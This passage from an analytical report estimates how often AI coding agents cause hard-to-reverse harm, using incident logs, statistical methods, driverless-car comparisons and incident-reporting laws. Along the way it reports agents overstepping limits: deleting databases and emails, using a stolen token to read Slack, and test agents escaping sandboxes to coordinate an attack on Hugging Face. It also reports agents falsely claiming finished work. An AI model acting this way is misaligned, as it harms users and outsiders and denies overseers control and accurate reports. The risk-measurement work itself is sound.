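An organisation with 100 developers, each running five agent sessions a day on 220 working days a year, would run 110,000 sessions a year. At the rate from everyday coding logs, 5.3 hard-to-reverse events per 10,000 sessions, it should expect about 59 such events a year. The 95% interval for that rate gives a range of 29 to 105.

Fifty-nine works out to about one per developer every 20 months. The range covers only chance variation in the 11 logged cases, not the other weaknesses of the logs.

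Comparing the 59 with the 13.8 negligent incidents a year that Ponemon Institute reports for the average organisation in its survey does not show that agents are four times as dangerous as careless staff, for several reasons.

The organisations differ in size. The 59 events come from 100 developers, while Ponemon's organisations range from fewer than 500 staff to more than 75,000. An average of 13.8 incidents a year would be one for every 36 employees at a company of 500, but one for every 5,400 at a company of 75,000.

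The severity differs even more. At Ponemon's average of $747,107 per negligent incident, 59 events would cost $44 million a year, or $440,000 per developer. No company would keep using a tool that did this, so most hard-to-reverse events must cost far less. In one of the 11 cases that Tang and colleagues found, an agent downgraded core software packages in an environment for training models, which may have lost somebody a day or two of work.

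Selection affects both figures, because Ponemon surveyed only organisations that had already had a material insider event, and the developers in the logs chose to publish their sessions.

Mistakes by agents and by people are also detected differently. Developers notice many of their agents' mistakes immediately and complain about them in the log. When a developer deletes her own unsaved work, she starts again, and the security staff whom Ponemon interviews never hear of it. Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison, which would count hard-to-reverse mistakes by people and by agents in the same team, on similar tasks and by the same rule.

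The decomposition can also be used to estimate how often agents meet hazards from how often they cause harm. In the controlled tests, agents caused harm in very roughly 25% of sessions that contained a hazard. If the same rate applies here, 5.3 harmful events per 10,000 sessions imply that agents meet about 21 hazards per 10,000 sessions, or about 235 a year in this organisation.

This result ignores the differences between the tests and the logs in models and in the threshold for harm. It also assumes that every hard-to-reverse event began with a hazard, that hazards trip agents as often in everyday work as in the tests, and that nobody catches or undoes anything. Changing just the last two assumptions moves the answer a great deal:

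| Chance of harm given a hazard | Share of harm that people catch or undo | Hazards met per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 5 |
| 25% | None | 21 |
| 25% | Half | 43 |
| 5% | Half | 214 |

The figure of 21 therefore can't replace a real count of hazards. If one in ten of the organisation's projects has a live database that the tests can reach, its developers probably meet hazards much more often than that figure indicates, and its risk is higher than an estimate based on the public logs.

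### What a clean record proves

An organisation that tries out an agent for a month may see no serious event at all. This limits how high the harm rate can be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each session ends in harm with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple approximation called the rule of three:

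**95% upper limit on the harm rate = 3 ÷ number of sessions without an event**

After 2,000 clean sessions, the upper limit on the rate is 15 per 10,000, nearly three times the 5.3 per 10,000 in the public logs. To show that its own rate is lower than the public one, the organisation would need about 5,600 clean sessions, which takes 11 or 12 working days at 500 sessions a day. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million sessions, it would need 3 million clean sessions, which would take 27 years at that pace.

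Small tests prove little by this standard. Wang, Alam and colleagues use a slightly different formula for their ROGUE-AI experiments. They calculate that finding no harm in 15 sessions is consistent with a harm rate of up to about 20%, and finding none in 30 sessions is consistent with a rate of up to 11%.

Driverless cars had the same problem at first. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) warned that, at the company's mileage then, low or zero counts of serious crashes gave only bounds on performance. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no such crashes would have to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

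The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed an event and that the sessions are independent, but agent sessions often aren't independent. Five thousand clean sessions in a project without hazards provide almost no evidence about a project whose tests run on the live database.

### Updating a human rate with agent data

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes starting from the usual rate of harm in a field and refining it as a system's own incidents accumulate. For this kind of updating with counts of rare events, the standard tool is the gamma-Poisson model, in which the number of events follows a Poisson distribution and a gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about their rate.

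In practice this comes down to adding up counts. The starting belief, or prior, acts like *a* events seen in *b* earlier sessions:

**updated rate = (*a* + events) ÷ (*b* + sessions)**

Suppose the organisation's 100 developers made 11 hard-to-reverse mistakes in the year before they had agents, and that five agent sessions do about as much work as one developer does in a day. The developers then made 11 mistakes in the equivalent of 110,000 sessions, or 1 per 10,000.

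The organisation could enter this record at full weight, with *a* = 11 and *b* = 110,000. But that would treat evidence about people as if it were evidence about agents. A more cautious choice is *a* = 1 and *b* = 10,000, which gives the same rate but much less weight. If agents then cause 4 events per 10,000 sessions, the estimates develop like this:

| Agent data so far | Estimate per 10,000 sessions, cautious prior | Estimate per 10,000 sessions, full-weight prior |
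|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 events in 10,000 sessions | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 44 events in 110,000 sessions | 3.75 | 2.5 |

After a year, the organisation still underestimates the risk by more than a third if it uses the full-weight prior, but its estimate is close to the agents' true rate if it uses the cautious prior. The 95% interval under the cautious prior already includes the true rate after the first 10,000 sessions, when it runs from 0.8 to 5.1 per 10,000.

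Actuaries have ways to estimate from data how much weight to give the prior, although the choice is still a judgement. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) asks how an insurer should price driverless cars in a city where they have hardly driven. The model takes a weighted average of each city's record and the whole group's. A city's record gets more weight when the cars have driven more miles there and when cities differ more from one another.

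Jang tested the model on 648 Waymo crashes in four urban areas over about 116 million miles. Each city's own record got a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, so the group's record counted for more than half of every city's estimate. An organisation with a few months of agent data should probably rely on other organisations' data to a similar degree, if it can get them.

Jang also treats each software release as a point where the risk may have changed, because the car's software in mid-2024 differed from the software a year earlier. Estimates for agents should also account for model changes, and one simple method is to halve both *a* and *b* whenever the model changes. This leaves the estimate unchanged at first but gives the new model's record more weight as it accumulates.

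An organisation that uses coding agents no longer needs a prior based on incident data about people. It can start from the public logs, which contain 11 events in 20,574 sessions, and reduce their weight because its own systems differ. For agents that handle invoices, bookings or patients' letters, a human rate is still the best available starting point.

### Human reliability analysis

Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long had to estimate human error from few accidents. They use human reliability analysis, in which an analyst divides a job into small tasks and gives each a human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. The analyst then adjusts each probability for working conditions and combines the probabilities for the whole job.

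For example, suppose an operator opens the wrong valve once in 1,000 attempts, and time pressure triples this to 3 in 1,000. If a second operator checks the valve and misses one error in ten, the wrong valve stays open 3 times in 10,000. But if both operators rely on the same faulty label, the second may miss half of the errors, and the figure rises to 15 in 10,000. (All of these numbers are invented.)

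This approach suits agents better than people in one respect, because a company can run an agent through the same rare task 30 times in an afternoon, while watching operators make thousands of attempts is slow and expensive. Wang, Alam and colleagues report that testing one model on their replications costs between $0.54 and $47. The harm rates they report are in effect error probabilities for specific tasks.

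Human error probabilities don't carry over to agents, because they reflect factors such as fatigue, training and the layout of a control room. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) describes newer systems that update a person's error probability as mental load, task complexity or environmental stress changes. An agent doesn't get tired, but its error rate can change severalfold when the same model runs in different software, or when a warning names the consequence of a command. An analyst would have to measure those effects from scratch.

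### How researchers compared driverless cars with human drivers

Driverless cars are the best precedent for comparing people with machines, because they do the same job as human drivers on the same roads, and exposure can be measured in miles for both. Even so, researchers had to do a lot of work to make the figures comparable.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared police-reported crashes of human drivers with crashes of driverless cars, which companies must report to the US road safety regulator. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, but people report far less. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of the driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

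Only 22% of 736 crashes met that severity threshold, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the research institute IIHS's summary of the study. With the same threshold applied to both groups, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. If the study had counted all of the driverless cars' crashes, and if the 22% also applies to them, their crash rate would have looked about 45% higher than that of human drivers.

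A second correction accounts for crashes that people don't report to the police. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that damage only property go unreported. Dividing the police count by the share of crashes reported, which is 68% for injury crashes and 40% for property damage, raises the human rate by 47% for injury crashes and makes it two and a half times as high for property damage.

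Waymo applies the 32% correction in its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious injuries, and the unreported crashes are mostly minor or moderate. A correction for unreported mistakes by office staff would also have to depend on severity, since a firm is much more likely to miss a misaddressed e-mail than a deleted database.

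The estimate also depends on which people the agent is compared with. Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own cars had similar rates in both cities. Comparing its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would show 66% fewer injury crashes instead of 90%. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Employers can similarly compare an agent with the average employee or with a careful expert.

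Comparing incident rates can also mislead if they count different units. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare its rate with the 3.3. Similarly, if an agent hands parts of a job to five helper agents, whoever calculates the incident rate has to decide whether to count one session or six.

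The cars also show that even a well-matched human rate can be a poor estimate of a machine's rate. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries, but they had three. The gap varied by type of crash. The cars had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 404, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies such changes in the mix of crashes. Estimates for agents should treat deletions, leaks and mistaken payments separately, because the ratio of agents' errors to people's is unlikely to be the same for all three.

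Much of this was possible only because Waymo publishes its mileage. The regulator requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and the other companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. Similarly, AI companies know how many sessions their customers run, but outsiders don't.

### What carries over from people to agents

An agent that works under an employee's login has the employee's access, and the same safeguards apply to both. A 48-hour delay on deletions or a backup in another location protects the data whether the employee or the agent gave the command.

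Some evidence suggests that surroundings matter more than who is acting. In ROGUE-AI, differences between hazards explained far more of the variation in harm than differences between models. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of four small open models on nine database systems. Agents attempted damaging actions in 36% to 62% of runs depending on the database, but in 50% to 56% depending on the model. The spread between databases was about four times the spread between models (95% interval 1.7 to 14.9).

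These studies make it plausible that a workplace where people often have accidents is also dangerous for agents, but they compare agents only with other agents, not with people doing the same tasks. A person might avoid many of the hazards because a colleague had mentioned them, whereas most agents start a session knowing only what they read in it. They can also lose that information during the session. Wang, Alam and colleagues list a case in which an assistant built on OpenClaw shortened its record of the conversation, lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without carrying them out, and then deleted more than 200 e-mails.

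The speed of agents also weakens the comparison with people. Many human mistakes stay small because the person, or someone nearby, notices partway through, but the PocketOS deletion was complete before anyone had time to notice it. Incident data about people will therefore overstate how much of an agent's harm people catch in time.

Agents also try more things than people do, and Bouke shows how the small risks of each attempt add up. If an agent has a 1% chance of exceeding its authority and a 1% chance of finishing properly on each attempt, it has a 9% chance of exceeding its authority within ten attempts. A person might give up after two attempts and ask for help, with a risk of about 2%.

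Human records also leave out most of the mistakes that people correct themselves, such as a wrong address that a clerk notices before pressing "send". Agents seem to depend much more on other people to catch their mistakes, since in the coding logs they seldom corrected one before the developer objected. The rate of recorded human errors is therefore a poor guide to how an unsupervised agent will perform.

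Finally, agents change faster than people. The skill of a country's drivers changes slowly, so last year's crash rate is a good guide to this year's. But OpenAI's internal tests flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misconduct about half as often as a model released two months earlier. A human incident rate may therefore be too low for one model and too high for the next.

Human data are fairly good for deciding which hazards to remove first but poor for predicting a rate. For serious car crashes, where the data are excellent and there is a shared measure of exposure, the human rate was wrong by a factor of almost 20. A company with only human data would be wise to consider rates from a tenth of the human rate to ten times that rate, and to narrow the range quickly with its own logs.

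### When many agents fail together

An average rate doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. The 59 yearly events in the example could happen about once every four working days, or all in one afternoon after a faulty update to a model that every developer uses. The yearly rate would be the same, but in the second case the team couldn't restore all 59 databases in the few hours it needs to restore one.

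Employees tend to make different mistakes because they differ in what they know and how they work. Agents are often copies of one model with the same instructions and tools, so there is a much greater danger that many of them will fail for the same reason.

If each of *N* agents fails with probability *p* and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

**1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ**

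If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 63%, and usually only one or two do. If the agents always fail together, the chance is 1%, but then all 100 fail. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Bouke notes that a shared model, a shared environment or a common difficulty in the tasks can break the independence that the first calculation requires.

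All of these were present in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the investigations that followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, in sandboxes that should have been isolated. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues' summary of the reports, agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and discovered that they could reach agents in other sandboxes. One of them set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, with no attacker directing them.

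A failure rate per agent would have been a very poor guide to this event, because the agents' failures weren't independent. Once the board existed, every agent that found it had help it would otherwise have lacked. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the start of the incident with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 asked for help on it. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 posted anything.

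Estimates of how widely such a failure could spread depend on what investigators conclude about its cause. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announces a report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default explanation. If that is the whole explanation, the danger is greatest in places with similar security gaps. The panel's more serious concern is that current training may lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety rules. Every copy of the model would have that kind of fault, including copies at unconnected companies.

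An organisation can allow for this by adding a separate term to its estimate. Suppose it has 59 scattered events a year at $2,000 each, costing $118,000 in total, and a 1% chance each year of a common-cause failure costing $5 million. The second term adds only $50,000 to the expected yearly loss, but a single $5 million loss might bankrupt the organisation. Data on employees' separate mistakes can't be used to estimate that 1%. Large outages of shared software, such as CrowdStrike's, are a closer reference class, although there have been few of them.

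## Which errors and misuses do the existing statistics miss?

Official statistics usually leave out cases where an AI agent deletes a company's files, pays the wrong supplier or reports that a failed job succeeded. Breach data mostly cover leaks, and the new AI laws mostly cover catastrophes. Both depend on someone noticing the harm and knowing that an agent caused it. An estimate based on published figures can therefore omit much of the harm even if every figure is correct.

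### Deletions, corrupted data and wrong payments

Verizon's best-known percentages are shares of breaches, and Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if a data leak is confirmed. A deletion like the one at PocketOS could therefore count as an incident but not a breach.

Verizon's statistics include few accidental deletions. Data or systems became unavailable in 53% of the incidents they cover, but mainly because of attacks such as ransomware.

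A firm would notice a missing database within hours, but corrupted data may go unnoticed for weeks. If an agent overwrites 500 correct prices with wrong ones, nothing leaks and the shop stays open, so the firm may keep copying the wrong prices into its backups.

A wrong payment may not count as a security incident. Suppose an agent allowed to pay suppliers sends $40,000 to the wrong one. The payment exposes no data, the system still works, and the ledger correctly shows where the money went. The accounts department will probably treat this as an overpayment and ask for the money back, without telling the security staff whom the Ponemon Institute interviews.

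### Near misses and safeguards that worked

Breach data and catalogues of agent incidents mostly leave out near misses, so it is hard to tell whether a firm had few incidents because its safeguards worked or because its agents happened to make few mistakes. Suppose agents at one firm attempt 100 mistaken deletions a year and a confirmation step stops 95 of them, while agents at another firm attempt five and nothing stops them. Both firms record five incidents. Only a count of blocked deletions would show that the first firm's agents make far more mistakes and that its safeguard stops most of them.

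Even serious near misses may go uncounted. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a security vendor's list, describes a case at Meta in which an employee acted on an agent's advice, and sensitive company and user data became accessible to unauthorised engineers for nearly two hours. Meta gave the case its second-highest severity rating but found no misuse of the data. Verizon doesn't count potential exposure as a breach. A count of agents' own actions might also leave the case out, because a person carried out the advice.

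### Errors that nobody notices

Suppose an agent copies 3,000 invoices into a new accounting system, skips 40 that it can't read, and reports that it copied them all. If its user believes the report, nobody will record an incident. The firm may discover months later that customers never paid those 40 invoices, but by then it may blame the old system or a clerk. Agents make false reports like this in both everyday coding sessions and controlled tests.

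Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both have missed, a method called capture–recapture. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one public repository and 16 in another. Six were in both, so the second repository contains 30% of the first one's incidents. If its 16 incidents are also 30% of all such incidents, the total is about 53. The two repositories together list 30, so about 23 would be missing from both.

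But the method assumes that inclusion in one list doesn't make inclusion in the other more likely. Both repositories rely on public reports, so they are likely to share the famous incidents and can't include errors that nobody noticed. The true number of missing cases is probably far higher than 23. Kumar and colleagues similarly warn that the overlap between their own sources can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

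### Small losses

Surveys and insurance claims mostly cover larger losses. A developer who finds an unnecessary $2,400 on a cloud bill will probably just pay it.

Small losses can still add up to more than the large ones. At the rate Tang and colleagues found in coding logs, the example organisation with 100 developers and 110,000 sessions a year would have about 7,300 episodes of easily reversed damage. If each episode takes half an hour to fix and an hour of work costs $80, the total would be about $290,000 a year. The organisation's 59 hard-to-reverse events, at $2,000 each, would cost $118,000. These unit costs are assumptions, but the example shows that a survey limited to serious incidents could miss most of the cost.

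### Harm to people who never used the agent

The travellers who arrived to collect their cars after the PocketOS deletion had not dealt with the agent that caused it. They would have complained to the rental firm, which may have known only that its booking software had failed. To trace a lost booking to the agent, somebody would have to combine information from the rental firm, PocketOS and Cursor.

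Wang, Zhu and colleagues found other cases that harmed people who had never used the agent. One is the Amazon outage linked to Kiro, although Amazon disputes the agent's role. These people are hard to count even when the cause is clear. Kumar and colleagues count records rather than victims, so a deletion counts once whether it affects one firm or a thousand.

The statistics capture even less of the harm to private individuals. Verizon excludes such harm unless it also affects an organisation's data, so its figures would not include the family that lost 15 years of photographs.

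### Agents that appear as employees

An agent that works under an employee's login usually appears in access logs under that employee's name. The logged name can even be that of someone who wasn't involved, as when an agent in one of Lim and Neo's audits submitted code under a colleague's name.

Unless investigators ask whether an agent was running, they will probably record its mistake as an ordinary user's or a developer's. Statistics on insiders are already vague. Verizon leaves unknown values out of its samples, and its breakdown of who made the mistakes covers only 861 of 1,750 error breaches.

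In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter says that companies' own agents now commonly cause unintended events that security staff have to deal with. He doesn't say how many of these events are recorded as human mistakes.

### How breach coding would classify an overeager agent

Verizon codes its cases with VERIS, a public vocabulary for describing security incidents. VERIS divides the actors behind an incident into external, internal and partner. Its *Actor Variables* (2014) lists 13 kinds of insider, from cashier to system administrator, all of them human jobs. An agent would have to be recorded as "other" or under the job of the person whose account it used.

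The PocketOS agent fits the other two categories no better. A partner is a business such as a supplier or hosting company, and it counts as the actor only if it initiated the incident. The external category includes criminals and random chance, but the agent was working for PocketOS and using the company's own token.

VERIS doesn't clearly make Crane the actor either. Under VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), a person whose only part was a contributory error is not an actor. Leaving a powerful token in a readable file seems to be such an error, at least if the agent counts as an actor. If the agent is just a tool, the actor is presumably whoever was using it.

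The type of action is equally uncertain. These are the four definitions in VERIS's *Threat Actions* that come closest:

| Category | Definition | Does the PocketOS deletion fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Something done incorrectly or inadvertently, but not a deliberate act that later proves unwise | Partly: the agent apparently mistook what it was deleting, but it chose to use the token |
| Misuse | Using entrusted access for an unintended purpose, with or without malice | Yes, if leaving the token in a readable file counts as entrusting it to the agent |
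| Hacking | Deliberately gaining access without authority by getting around a security mechanism | Doubtful: nobody authorised this use, but no lock stood in the way |
| Malware | Malicious code that changes a device without its owner's informed consent | No: the agent wasn't malicious |

VERIS allows several actions per incident, so the best classification here is probably both "error" and "misuse". Its motives also go beyond malice and accident, which it records as "not applicable", to include "convenience", which suits an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task.

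Still, two careful coders could classify the same event differently, which would change the statistics. In one of OpenAI's replays, GPT-6 Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. If this happened at a real company, a coder who called it hacking could count it in Verizon's figure for credential abuse, along with thefts by criminals. A coder who called it misuse would leave it out, because that figure excludes errors and misuse.

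Planned revisions to VERIS may not fix this, because the overview of future versions in its official repository doesn't mention AI agents. Version 1.4 is to repair the vocabulary's structure, and version 2.0 may record the order of events. Recording the order would help with agents, since the PocketOS loss came from a sequence of steps, but a simple field for whether an agent took the action would help more.

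Adding such a field would also make agent incidents seem to surge in its first year. Verizon recently saw a similar effect with ransomware. The share of incidents with interruptions rose significantly, partly because Verizon began to record the resulting downtime more consistently.

### What reporting laws would capture

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

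A deleted company database falls far below these thresholds. Even Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million was less than half the property threshold. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's definitions but shortens the deadline.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, because its definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property. The Act doesn't specify how large the harm must be or whether business data count as property. A permanently lost database might qualify, but the one PocketOS lost probably wouldn't, because it was recovered within two days. One reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but not ordinary coding agents. Another covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

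| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reports, and when | Would a deleted company database qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main rules postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Providers, usually within 15 days | Rarely |
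| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force since August 2025 | Model developers, without undue delay | Possibly, if the loss is serious and permanent |
| OECD common reporting framework | Voluntary | Whoever adopts it | Yes, as harm to property |

The OECD's framework is a template for describing AI incidents consistently, and it creates no duty to report. The OECD monitor, which uses the same basic definition, labelled GPT-5.6's deletions an AI incident with economic or property harm, but that label is AI-generated and not an official OECD view. *AI incident response sketching problem space*, a set of slides from NIST, the US standards agency, has a similarly broad working definition that covers any harm from the use or malfunction of an AI system.

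The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, is older than the AI laws but may capture more deletions, because it counts the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach. A European car rental firm that lost its customers' bookings might have to notify the regulator. But firms don't have to report whether an AI agent was involved, so regulators could receive many reports of deletions by agents without being able to count them.

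The AI laws also require developers to report incidents, though developers may not know what happened. Anthropic can see that its model issued a command, but only the customer knows that the deleted volume held the live database and what the loss cost.

### What aviation does about near misses

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations, including those that harmed nobody. If a pilot misreads an instruction, descends too far and climbs back in time, accident statistics won't include the mistake, but the pilot can report it to NASA.

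People report their own mistakes to NASA partly because they get something in return. NASA doesn't regulate aviation, and it removes names before publishing anything. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. When several reports describe a hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA can alert whoever is able to remove it.

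A similar system for agents would need an independent operator and some protection for the companies and employees who report. The operator could warn hosting companies about delete commands that agents misunderstand before an agent wipes a live database. It would also have to combine duplicate reports, as NASA does, because the customer, the agent's maker and the hosting company might all report the same event.

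But such reports can't yield a rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself says the reports cannot show how often events happen in total or establish a stable trend. Suppose pilots report a certain mistake 400 times in a year. The mistake happened 800 times if they report half of all cases, but 40,000 times if they report one in a hundred. Aviation authorities know how many flights took place, but they can't calculate a rate without also knowing what share of mistakes pilots report. The 400 reports show only that the mistake happened at least 400 times, and a rise to 500 could just mean that pilots had become more willing to report.

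Near misses are easier to record for agents than for pilots, because software can log a blocked action without anybody deciding to report it. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, so it could count how many of those deletions customers cancel. Dividing the cancelled deletions by all deletions would give a true rate, though it would measure near misses only roughly, because some customers will have changed their minds.

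### The data needed for a true rate

Public incident reports lack most of the details needed to compare risks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that reports seldom describe consistently whether the agent needed approval, whether it ran in the background and how much it could do. Kumar and colleagues had too little information on agents' privileges or on financial losses to analyse either. These are the main fields that would be needed:

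| Field | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions or actions | All of them, including those without trouble | Supplies the denominator |
| Permissions | What the agent could read, change, delete or spend | Separates agents that can do serious harm from those that can't |
| Model | The model's version and the software that runs it | Shows whether an update changed the rate |
| Supervision | Whether a person approved each step, watched or was absent | Shows how far the rate depends on people catching mistakes |
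| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the damage, and how long it took | Separates nuisances from lasting harm |
| Loss | Money, working hours and data lost, and who lost them | Supplies the severity, including harm to outsiders |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends collecting more sensitive material, such as the agent's written reasoning, which voluntary databases usually lack. This would help investigators understand why an agent failed, but basic facts about sessions in which nothing went wrong matter more for calculating how often agents fail.

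Suppose 30 of 40 harmful deletions happened in unsupervised sessions. This seems to show that supervision makes agents safer, but it depends on how many sessions of each kind there were:

| | Unsupervised sessions | Harm rate per 10,000, unsupervised | Harm rate per 10,000, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| If most sessions are unsupervised | 80,000 of 100,000 | 3.75 | 5 |
| If most sessions are supervised | 20,000 of 100,000 | 15 | 1.25 |

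A company can count all sessions automatically, investigate every known harmful event, and record the remaining fields for only a random sample of the other sessions. If 20% of the sampled sessions are unsupervised, about 20% of all sessions probably are too. Reviewing the same sample for mistakes would also give some idea of how many users missed, although the sample would seldom include rare disasters.

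These records will be misleading if the agent shares an employee's login. Giving each agent its own account would let the company separate the agent's actions from the employee's and limit the agent's permissions without restricting the employee. AI companies could then supply the number of sessions for each model, and their customers could add data on permissions and losses, since neither group has all the information.
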